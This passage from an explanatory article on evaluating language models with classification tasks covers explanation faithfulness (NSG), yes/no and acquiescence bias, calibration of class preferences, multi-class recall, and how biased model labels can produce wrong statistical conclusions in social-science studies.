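| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 72.2% |

None of the 18 models reached 90% on the bank campaign. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, scored highest on breast cancer. Mayne and colleagues note that it almost always chooses the same class, so it probably answered "no recurrence" for nearly every patient. A reader who didn't know the base rate might conclude that it was the best at predicting recurrence.

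The comparison is only approximate, because deleting duplicate rows or selecting similar cases can change the mix of labels, so an evaluator should recount the labels in the final test set.

The strength of a natural label also depends on how it was produced. Mayne and colleagues list the employee table as synthetic, so its labels don't record whether real people left a company. Most models scored lowest on this table, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.8%. Even a model with accurate information about why people resign could score badly if the synthetic data follow a different pattern.

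### Real cases that differ in one or two facts

A table with many rows usually describes some people who are nearly alike. If a model gives two of them different answers, the likely reason is the facts that differ between them. As with the two heart patients who differed only in age, a changed answer isn't a flip.

Mayne and colleagues binned the data and measured similarity by counting the columns in which two records differed. For each record, they looked for neighbours that differed from it in at most two columns. They skipped records with fewer than ten neighbours, and for the rest they picked neighbours with a mix of labels. They then sampled 1,000 pairs from each table, for a total of 7,000 including the Moral Machines pairs.

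In one pair from the employee table, the first employee is a married woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, a low salary and an entry-level sales job. She has been at the company for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasised the combination of low pay and a junior job at her age and level of education.

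The second employee has the same profile except for a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. Both results fit the reasons the models had given. But two facts changed at once, so the degree, rather than time at the company, may have changed GPT-5.2's answer.

Changing one fact at a time would identify the cause more clearly, but it can produce people who couldn't exist. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that edits one fact, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about her would be weak evidence of how it treats real patients. Using real neighbours avoids this problem, but the test then leaves out people with unusual combinations of facts, because they have few neighbours.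 A doctor might particularly want to know how a model handles those patients.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues used the pairs to test whether models' explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect how the models decide. If GPT-5.2 really relies on time at the company, reading its explanation should help someone predict its answer about the second employee.

Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the tested model's answer to it, and the second case. It predicts the tested model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor's accuracy is $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$, the normalized simulatability gain is

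$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions less accurate.

The study used five predictors and averaged their results. Some of these are shown below.

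| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Of the 18 models, Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest NSG and Gemma 3 4B had the highest. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, and the best ones removed about a third of their errors. But between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

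Much of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The replacements therefore kept about nine tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth is the better evidence that a model's explanation contains information about how that model decides.

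Part of the benefit also comes from correcting the predictors, which often assumed, without an explanation, that a changed case would get a changed answer. Qwen3-32B, for example, predicted a change in 38.8% of the pairs where the tested model had given the same answer twice, and explanations reduced this to 20.4%. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from explanations. The predictors' accuracies imply an NSG of a little under 25% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 33% to 36% for each of the other three.

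### One wording for every case

All cases in a table share one question, so its wording can't make some patients harder to judge than others, but an awkward wording can push every answer in the same direction. In a benchmark with thousands of separately written questions, some of these effects would average out.

A label question is easy to reword, since rewriting one sentence changes the entire test. Mayne and colleagues tried three prompts for Qwen3-32B on the heart disease, income and breast cancer tables. For heart disease, the prompts told the model to act as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. Across the three tables, the prompts gave NSGs of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

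This is only weak evidence that label questions are robust to rewording. The prompts varied in role but not in class names or patient description. The NSG is also an average, so it could stay the same even if many individual diagnoses changed.

Because models' answers vary by chance, even a perfect explanation couldn't make them fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an ideal predictor, which always names a model's most frequent answer, would reach an NSG of at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%, so random variation explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

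The limits also indicate how consistent the models were. Predictors without explanations were right about Qwen3-32B 71.2% of the time, so the ideal predictor's accuracy is

$$0.712 + 0.778 \times (1 - 0.712) \approx 0.94$$

Qwen3-32B therefore departed from its usual answer about 6% of the time. The same calculation gives just under 3% for Gemma 3 27B.

### Follow-up questions that need other facts

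Researchers had already tested explanations with yes/no questions instead of records. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions from the StrategyQA benchmark, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explain their answers. The same two models then wrote follow-up questions, and people used the explanations to predict how the models would answer them.

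The prompt for writing follow-up questions included a worked example. In it, a model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it, and it answers no because the bird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it, and the expected answer is yes because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

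But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If a model had learned that a bill weighs half a gram, it would answer no, and its explanation would be scored as misleading even though the answer is consistent with comparing weights. Mayne and colleagues object that such a question mainly tests the model's knowledge of the world. Chen and colleagues knew about this problem but told people to fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge, because checking the model's knowledge for every follow-up would take too long.

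How much this affected their results is unclear. Most of the other examples in the prompt also need outside facts, but easier ones that GPT-4 is unlikely to get wrong, such as that the White House is a building. Neighbouring records reduce the problem because both descriptions list the same kinds of facts, but they don't eliminate it. If the second patient has high cholesterol and the explanation for the first doesn't mention cholesterol, the predictor still has to guess how much weight the model gives it.

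People correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions about 81% of the time when it had explained its reasoning before answering the original question, and about 84% when it had explained afterwards. These figures include only follow-up questions whose answers people thought they could infer from the explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

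Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. They used seven kinds of follow-up to StrategyQA questions. Language models wrote three kinds freely, and the other four made a specific change to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding background facts. GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1 then predicted the answers under both conditions.

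Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. They also made the judges less likely to assume that a model would repeat its first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a language model wrote the follow-up, the judges repeated that answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often after reading the explanation.

Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the scoring, because Hong and Roth counted a judge's answer as wrong when it replied that it couldn't guess. In one typical comparison, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% with explanations, but the share of questions it guessed on also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have been about 69% without explanations and 85% with them,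 a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

Hong and Roth also had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers and required them to choose yes or no every time. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance with 700 predictions in each condition.

These results are less encouraging than those from the tables. The yes/no format may be one reason, but the predictors in this study were also people rather than language models, and they predicted an older model. A fair comparison would need the same people and the same tested model in both formats.

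### More than two classes

Mayne and colleagues used only tables with two classes, but many datasets have more. For instance, a tumour can have one of three grades, and a company may sort complaints into several types. With more than two classes, the evaluator also has to know which classes the model confuses with each other.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 complaints, of which 700 are about billing, 200 about delivery and 100 about damaged goods. A confusion matrix compares the recorded types with the model's answers, using one row for each recorded type and one column for each type the model can choose.

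| Recorded type | Model answers "billing" | Model answers "delivery" | Model answers "damage" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 560 | 90 | 50 | 80% |
| Delivery | 30 | 150 | 20 | 75% |
| Damage | 10 | 25 | 65 | 65% |

Recall is the share of a class that the model gets right, which is the same as accuracy per class. If $n_k$ is the number of cases recorded as class $k$ and $c_k$ is the number of those that the model labels correctly, then with $K$ classes

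$$\text{average recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

The model's average recall is 73.3%, and its accuracy is $(560+150+65)/1000 = 77.5\%$. A model that always answers "billing" would be 70% accurate, only 7.5 points lower. Its recall would be 100% for billing and 0% for the other two classes, so its average recall would be 33.3%, 40 points lower.

Average recall reveals any model that ignores the complaints, because such a model's expected average over the $K$ classes is $1/K$, whichever class it chooses most often. Similarly, a model that ignored the content of Ovcharov's law exam would average 25% over the four option positions.

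Recall doesn't show how far to trust a particular answer. To judge that, the evaluator has to read down the answer's column. The model answered "damage" 135 times and was right 65 times, or 48%. Although the model found most of the real damage complaints, if the shop forwards all 135 to the warehouse, more than half will be there by mistake.

Small classes also make average recall less certain. If the shop had tested only 100 complaints, 10 of them would be about damage. One changed answer among those 10 would move the recall for damage by 10 points and the average by 3.3, but the accuracy by only 1. Average recall also gives every class equal weight, which suits a hospital that mustn't miss a rare disease better than a shop that wants to forward as many complaints correctly as possible.

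### When the label is a poor answer key

A recorded label can be wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class table are wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. A model that gives the true answer with probability $a$ then scores

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the people who recorded the labels, its score can be too high instead. When two doctors would disagree about a diagnosis, the table usually contains only the one that one of them entered.

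A correct label may still be impossible to predict. Whether breast cancer returns depends on much more than the nine facts in the table. Suppose ten patients have the same description, and the cancer returns in three of them. The best possible answer is "no recurrence" for all ten, which is right seven times. For a whole table, the highest accuracy anyone can expect is

$$A_{\max} = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_k P(k \mid x)$$

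where $P(x)$ is the share of cases with description $x$, and $P(k \mid x)$ is the share of those cases with label $k$. An evaluator can estimate this only for descriptions that many people share, and has to do so before deleting duplicate rows.

Without an estimate of this limit, it is hard to interpret a low score. The best result on heart disease, 61.0%, could mean that the models judge patients badly or that the binned records don't contain enough information. The models' reported confidence doesn't help distinguish these explanations: across all the tables with correct answers, they were right 57.3% of the time when they reported high confidence and 58.1% when they reported medium confidence. A better check would be to train a simple statistical model on the same descriptions and measure how well it predicts the labels of other patients.

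Models may also have seen the tables in training. The heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer tables have been public since the late 1980s, and the census table since 1996. Mayne and colleagues used three language models to search more than 145,000 explanations for signs that a model had recognised a test. They found six clear cases, and in four of them Gemini 3 Pro had recognised the diabetes dataset.

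Recognition may be more common than that. One of the study's example explanations calls the census dataset by its name, "Adult", which doesn't appear in the prompt. But a model can recognise a dataset without remembering each person's label. The best score on diabetes, 67.4% by Gemini 3 Pro, is far below what a model would get if it had memorised the labels and could match them to the descriptions. A more plausible risk is that models have learned general patterns from articles about these datasets, such as which columns predict a high income.

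These questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. Organisations record diagnoses, purchases and resignations, but a table can't easily replace an exam question about how to apply a law or prove a theorem. Even within medicine, the questions test whether a model can predict an outcome from a few facts, not whether it knows which further test to order. Some of the data are also specific to one population or period. The diabetes table covers only women of Pima heritage, a Native American people, and $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994 than it is now.

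Moral Machines has no recorded correct answers, so it lacks the main advantage of the other datasets. A program generated the dilemmas, and the model chooses "Case 1" or "Case 2". Those names stand for different outcomes in each dilemma, so the question is closer to a lettered choice with two options than to a label question. The explanations were least useful on this dataset, with an average NSG of 6.0%. For Gemma 3 12B, the NSG was −30.4%, meaning the explanations made the predictions worse.

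In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both cited the principle that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve. A preference for "Case 1" can't explain this, because continuing was "Case 1" both times. Each model answered each version only once, so chance might explain one reversal, but is less likely to explain the same reversal in both models. Swerving contradicts the principle they cited, but there is no correct label to show which answer was wrong.

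## The same case asked as a label, a yes/no question and a lettered choice

Mayne and colleagues asked about each case in only one format, so their results can't show whether a model would judge the same patient or employee differently if asked in another format. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the case fixed and change only the question and the permitted answers.

### Contract clauses asked five ways

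People who fill in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. He took 7,595 cases from nine two-class datasets of legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In each case, annotators had already recorded the class, such as whether a contract clause is valid. He then asked about every case in five ways:

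| Format | Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label question | What kind of clause is this? | Valid; Void |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Yes; No |
| Agreement | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes; No |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes; No |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | Yes; No |

Braun gave the resulting 37,975 prompts to five models. An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent pattern, but Braun points out that it used older models (Llama 2 and GPT-3) and ambiguous questions that began "wouldn't you say".

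In English, all five models chose the second class 31% to 203% more often when the label question became a yes/no question in which "no" stood for that class. An acquiescence bias would instead have led them to choose the first class more often, since "yes" stood for it. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no". In German and Polish, the direction varied from model to model.

His results for the individual tasks also contain the number of correct answers. Added up over the seven English tasks, they give the following picture:

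| Model | Second class, label question | "No", yes/no question | Accuracy, label question | Accuracy, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 41.0% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% | 29.3% | 59.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9% | 62.8% | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 63.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% |

The second class is correct for 50.5% of these items. The three smallest models chose it far too rarely in the label question, so much of their shift towards "no" corrected that bias. Four of the five models were also more accurate with the yes/no question, by 12 to 22 percentage points, so a label question is not always the safer format.

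For Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, the shift towards "no" comes entirely from one task, which asks whether a clause caps a party's liability. Excluding that task, GPT-4o chose the second class for 58.0% of items in the label question and answered "no" for 51.8% in the yes/no question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 56.2% and 50.9%. The correct answer is "no" for 50.8% of these items, so neither model noticeably favours "no" on plain yes/no questions outside this task.

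In the disagreement question, "no" stands for the first class, so an unbiased model should answer "no" as often as it chose the first class in the label question. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first class 2,915 times but answered "no" only 1,390 times. Braun's strongest argument that the word "no" itself attracts the models relies on a different comparison, in which four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second class.

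A better check is to combine the answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", as Huang did with opposite verbs, since an unbiased model would say "yes" half the time overall. In Braun's English data, the four open models answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time, so these results don't show a general bias towards "no".

Some models also seem to have answered as if the word "disagree" weren't in the question. When Braun asked whether they disagreed that a clause stops a party from soliciting the other's customers, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-4o were right on 2% to 5% of the clauses, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

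On the German clauses, switching from the label question to a yes/no question raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy but made its answers less useful to a lawyer looking for void clauses. Only 37 of the 755 clauses are labelled void, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 95%. In the label question, Llama 3.1 8B classified 444 clauses as void, including 26 of the 37, and its accuracy was 43%. When asked whether each clause was void, it answered "yes" only 34 times and found only 4 of the 37, but its accuracy rose to 92%.

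### When the class names are the problem

Braun had to invent class names for most of the label questions, because the English datasets originally used yes/no questions. This is an important disadvantage compared with the questions that Mayne and colleagues built from tables.

The task on soliciting customers isolates the effect of those names because the label question and the yes/no question have exactly the same wording and differ only in the permitted answers. One version permits "Restricted" and "Unrestricted", and the other permits "Yes" and "No". With the labels, all five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses and so were 50% accurate. With "Yes" and "No", their accuracy was between 94% and 98%. The background text for this task was about liability caps, apparently by mistake, but it was the same in both versions and so can't explain the difference.

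The models could clearly recognise the right clauses, so the label names must have caused the errors. Contract clauses usually restrict someone, and a model may have called a clause "Restricted" because it contained a different kind of restriction. "Other" would have been a more accurate name for the remaining clauses.

The task on liability caps has a similar flaw. Its permitted answers are "Cap" and "Uncapped", but neither fits a clause that doesn't mention liability. GPT-4o answered "Cap" for 1,226 of the 1,246 clauses, although only half of them cap liability. In the yes/no version it made the opposite error and missed 414 of the 623 caps. Another task is to name what a clause forbids a party to do, which presupposes that the clause forbids something. GPT-4o answered "Disclose" for 80 of 82 clauses, and half of those answers were wrong.

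Order may also have affected the answers to the label questions. The classes have no letters, but the prompt still has to list them, and Braun always listed the class that corresponds to "yes" first. A model that favours the first item in a list would therefore have chosen that class too often. Braun didn't repeat the label questions with the classes reversed, so his data can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for a name. An evaluator can separate them by rotating the list of classes, as with the options of a lettered choice.

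Braun ran each prompt once, at a temperature of 1, so some individual answers changed by chance, but chance can't explain why all five models moved from 50% to over 90% on the same task.

### "No" when the model doesn't know

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, matched the content of the formats more closely by asking each item once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between two options that stand for the same answers. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether 1 + 1 equals 2, but picks "1 + 1 equals 2" over "1 + 1 does not equal 2". Its "no" then comes from a bias towards that word, not from an error about the sum.

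To measure this, they first subtract the accuracy on items whose correct answer is positive from the accuracy on items whose correct answer is negative:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{negative}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{positive}}$$

The negative bias score compares this difference in the two formats:

$$\text{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{two options}}\right)$$

If half of the items have a negative answer, the NBS is the increase in the model's share of negative answers when the two-option question is asked as a yes/no question. That share is $(1+\Delta)/2$. For example, a model that gets 90% of the negative items and 60% of the positive ones right in the yes/no format has $\Delta = 0.30$ and answers "no" 65% of the time. If it gets 78% and 74% right with two options, $\Delta$ is 0.04 and it picks the negative option 52% of the time, so the NBS is 0.13.

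Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. Before comparing the formats, they checked each model's knowledge and sorted the items separately for each one, by whether it answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. For the datasets that already had yes/no questions, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and they kept only items on which it made the same choice in all three shuffled orders. For the others, it answered freely or replied "Unanswerable".

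The lean towards "no" was strongest on items for which the model had no answer, where the NBS was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Letter preferences similarly decide the answer mainly when the model has no other basis for choosing.

Caution about unfamiliar claims can't fully explain the difference between the formats. Someone who has no idea whether a named person directed a film should probably say "no", because most people didn't direct it. But the same reasoning applies when the two answers appear as options, and there the models showed no consistent lean in either direction.

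Supplying a passage with the needed facts reduced the bias. So, in most cases, did allowing the model to reply "Unanswerable", but this option also removed correct answers. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct negative answer once it had that option, on items for which it had shown that it knew the answer:

| Model | Yes/no question | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 1.0% |
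| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 8.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 4.7% |

Llama and Qwen are much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they have to express the same knowledge as "no". An evaluator who adds an "I don't know" option to a yes/no test may therefore underestimate a small model's knowledge.

Asking the models to reason step by step increased the NBS in most cases. Their accuracy with two options improved, while their yes/no answers improved little or got worse. In contrast, Huang found that the bias of several Claude models towards "no" shrank when they reasoned at length. The results may differ because Song and colleagues only added an instruction to the prompts of models from 2024, but the two studies also used very different questions.

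Song and colleagues also tried a hybrid format, which keeps the question the same but changes the answers to "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". For every model except Mistral, this usually weakened the lean towards negative answers and improved the overall score. They take this as evidence that having to write the word "no" causes part of the bias. But "Yes" is option A in their example, so a preference for A, or for the first option, could also explain the result by offsetting a lean towards "no" without removing it. Swapping the two answers would distinguish these explanations.

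One possible mechanism involves attention. Song and colleagues measured how much attention later tokens pay to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction, using a score from earlier work by Yu and colleagues. For one attention head, each later token contributes

$$(a_{\text{yes}} + a_{\text{no}})\,\log\frac{a_{\text{no}}}{a_{\text{yes}}}$$

where $a_{\text{yes}}$ and $a_{\text{no}}$ are the amounts of attention it pays to the two words. The contribution is positive when "No" gets more attention. Adding "Unanswerable" to the prompt lowered the total for Llama and Qwen and raised it for Mistral, and the negative bias changed in the same directions. The match is suggestive, but it covers only three models and doesn't show that the attention causes the answers.

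The newest model in either study, Mistral Small 24B in Braun's, dates from January 2025, so the results don't establish which format suits 2026 models. Huang's comparison of replies in words and in letters included newer models, but it used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed correct answer, so it can't show which format is more accurate.

### More than two classes

Software developers sort the requirements for a program into classes such as usability, security and performance. In *How Effective are Generative Large Language Models in Performing Requirements Classification?*, Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao (2025) tested six ways of asking language models for a requirement's class. Some prompts stated the class as a claim, some asked a yes/no question, and others defined the class before stating the claim. Three tasks had two classes each, one had four and one had ten.

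The table gives the average weighted recall for each prompt. The study weights each class's recall by the number of cases in that class, so weighted recall equals accuracy.

| Prompt | Two classes | Four or ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| "This requirement is about usability" | 47% | 16% |
| "This requirement belongs to usability" | 53% | 14% |
| "Is this requirement about usability?" | 49% | 15% |
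| "Does this requirement belong to usability?" | 50% | 13% |
| Definition, then "is about" | 52% | 17% |
| Definition, then "belongs to" | 50% | 17% |

The models Alhoshan and colleagues tested scored too close to chance to show which format is better, although the paper concludes that plain claims work best. Random guessing would average 50% on the two-class tasks and 17.5% on the other two, and no prompt did much better than that. Always choosing the larger class would score about 60% on the two-class tasks. The models were small, with between 560 million and 8 billion parameters.

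The same problem affects their test of class names. Average accuracy on the two-class tasks was 50% whether they wrote the names in lower case, in capitals or with an initial capital. They interpret this as robustness, but a model that is mostly guessing would produce the same result.

### Correcting a preference for a class

Models can favour even well-chosen class names for reasons unrelated to the case. Zhao and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Hasan and colleagues, found that when a classification prompt includes worked examples, models favour class names made of common words, classes that appear often among the examples, and classes that appear near the end of the examples. If three of the four examples in a prompt for sorting complaints are about billing, the model may lean towards "billing" on the next complaint, and may lean further if the last example is about billing.

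Their correction, known as contextual calibration, measures this preference by replacing the case with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Everything else in the prompt stays the same. If $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for case $x$, and $p(k \mid \varnothing)$ is the probability for the empty input, the corrected probability is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)/p(k \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)/p(j \mid \varnothing)}$$

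Suppose a model gives "heart disease" a probability of 0.70 when the patient's record is empty, and 0.60 for a real patient. Its uncorrected answer for the patient is "heart disease". Dividing each of the patient's probabilities by the matching empty-record probability gives $0.60/0.70 = 0.86$ for "heart disease" and $0.40/0.30 = 1.33$ for "no heart disease". These rescale to 0.39 and 0.61 so that they add up to one, and the corrected answer is "no heart disease".

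With two classes, the correction only moves a threshold, like the corrections for a lean towards "yes" or "no". The answer is now "heart disease" only if the model gives it a probability above 0.70, rather than 0.50.

A model's preference for one label on an empty input may also be justified. Mayne and colleagues' prompt for the bank campaign states that 10% of the people contacted subscribed, so a model should give "subscribed" a probability of about 0.10 for an empty record. Dividing by the empty-record probabilities would then predict "subscribed" for every customer with a probability above 0.10. A customer with a probability of 0.30 would get a corrected probability of 0.79, even though "no subscription" would be right seven times out of ten.

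PriDe, which corrects for letter preferences, avoids this problem by rotating the options so that each appears at every letter equally often. The classes in a dataset aren't balanced in this way, and an evaluator can't reassign the label "heart disease" to healthy patients to see what the model does.

Later work estimated the preference differently. According to Hasan and colleagues, Fei and colleagues (2023) replaced the empty input with words from the subject area. This makes sense because medical terms may push a model towards "heart disease" even if they describe no particular patient. Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the model's average prediction over a batch of test cases. That average reflects how the model behaves on real cases, but it also reflects the true mix of classes. If 90% of the patients are healthy and the model's predictions reflect that, dividing by the average would make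 the model diagnose too many people.

A different problem arises when the model spreads its probability over several ways of saying the same thing. According to Hasan and colleagues, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) traced some distortions to this. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "heart disease", 0.25 to "cardiac disease" and 0.35 to "no heart disease". It gives a total of 0.55 to the patient being ill, but an evaluator who compares only the permitted answers, "heart disease" and "no heart disease", would record "no heart disease". This error is less likely when the model reads the permitted answers and then writes out its choice.

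Most of these results come from models from 2021 to 2024. Hasan and colleagues argue that the problem persists, since many of the newer models in their logic test were still strongly biased toward "yes" or "no". They tested only those two answers, so their results don't show how strongly the same models are biased toward particular class names.

### When a study depends on the labels

Social scientists increasingly use language models instead of research assistants to classify texts such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos. They use thousands of these labels to test whether two groups of texts differ, so a single wrong label matters little, but bias in the model's labels can change the result.

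Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from a language model lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 human-labeled classification tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the model's labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

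The overall risk in the last column gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

| Labels from | Finds a difference that isn't there | Misses a real difference | Reverses a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
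| Random choice of label | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Random labels rarely produce a false difference because their errors affect both groups equally. GPT-4o's labels produced one for about a quarter of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, so its errors must often have affected one group more than the other.

Very few such errors can create a false difference between groups. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 1,000 tweets, and 200 tweets in each group are hostile. A model's only mistake is to label 40 harmless tweets in the first group as hostile. Its accuracy is 98%, but its labels show 24% hostile tweets in one group and 20% in the other, which is a significant difference ($p \approx 0.03$). If the 40 errors had been split evenly between the groups, the labels would have shown no difference. Baumann and colleagues found real cases of this kind, including one where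 a model scored 93% on a measure that combines precision and recall, yet its labels led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses.

A format bias could produce such uneven errors even if it is equally strong for every text. A bias towards "yes" changes the answer mainly when "yes" and "no" are otherwise about equally likely. If one group writes more ironically or ambiguously than the other, this will happen more often with its texts, and the bias will add more false "yes" labels to that group. Baumann and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

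The 31% includes every kind of labelling error, so it doesn't measure the effect of prompt wording alone. It also isn't the share of published findings that a model would overturn, because the researchers generated the hypotheses themselves. About half of those hypotheses split the texts by a keyword instead of by information that came with the dataset. Many of the wrong conclusions come from results close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, where a few changed labels can change the outcome. When the human labels gave a p-value just above the threshold, the models reported a false difference in close to 70% of cases. But wrong conclusions remained common further from the threshold.

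Prompt design did little to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Whether the prompt included examples accounted for 0.1% of the variance that the researchers could explain, and the level of detail for 0.01%. Neither choice makes a prompt reliably safer once the accuracy of its labels is taken into account. But a paraphrase can still create a false difference for one hypothesis and remove one for another, and these effects cancel out in an average over thousands of hypotheses.

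A researcher who wants a particular result can exploit this variation. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Both figures rise with the number of combinations tried, as does the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording. They also mix the effects of changing the model with those of changing the prompt.

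The seven models and their prompts give at least 35 combinations per task, but for about 30% of these hypotheses, no combination produced a false difference. If each combination had independently produced one about a quarter of the time, almost every hypothesis would have had at least one. Models and prompts therefore tend to fail on the same hypotheses. Trying several prompts can reveal that a result is fragile, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

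Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results, and reporting every combination. They also found that a small set of human labels can produce fewer false discoveries than a large set of machine labels. Tests based on 100 human labels alone found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added the model's labels without correcting for its errors. However, a small sample misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was still about 20%.

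The newest models in the study were from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and every reply was limited to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Current models that reason before they answer might label the texts more accurately, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't show whether their remaining errors fell more evenly on the two groups.
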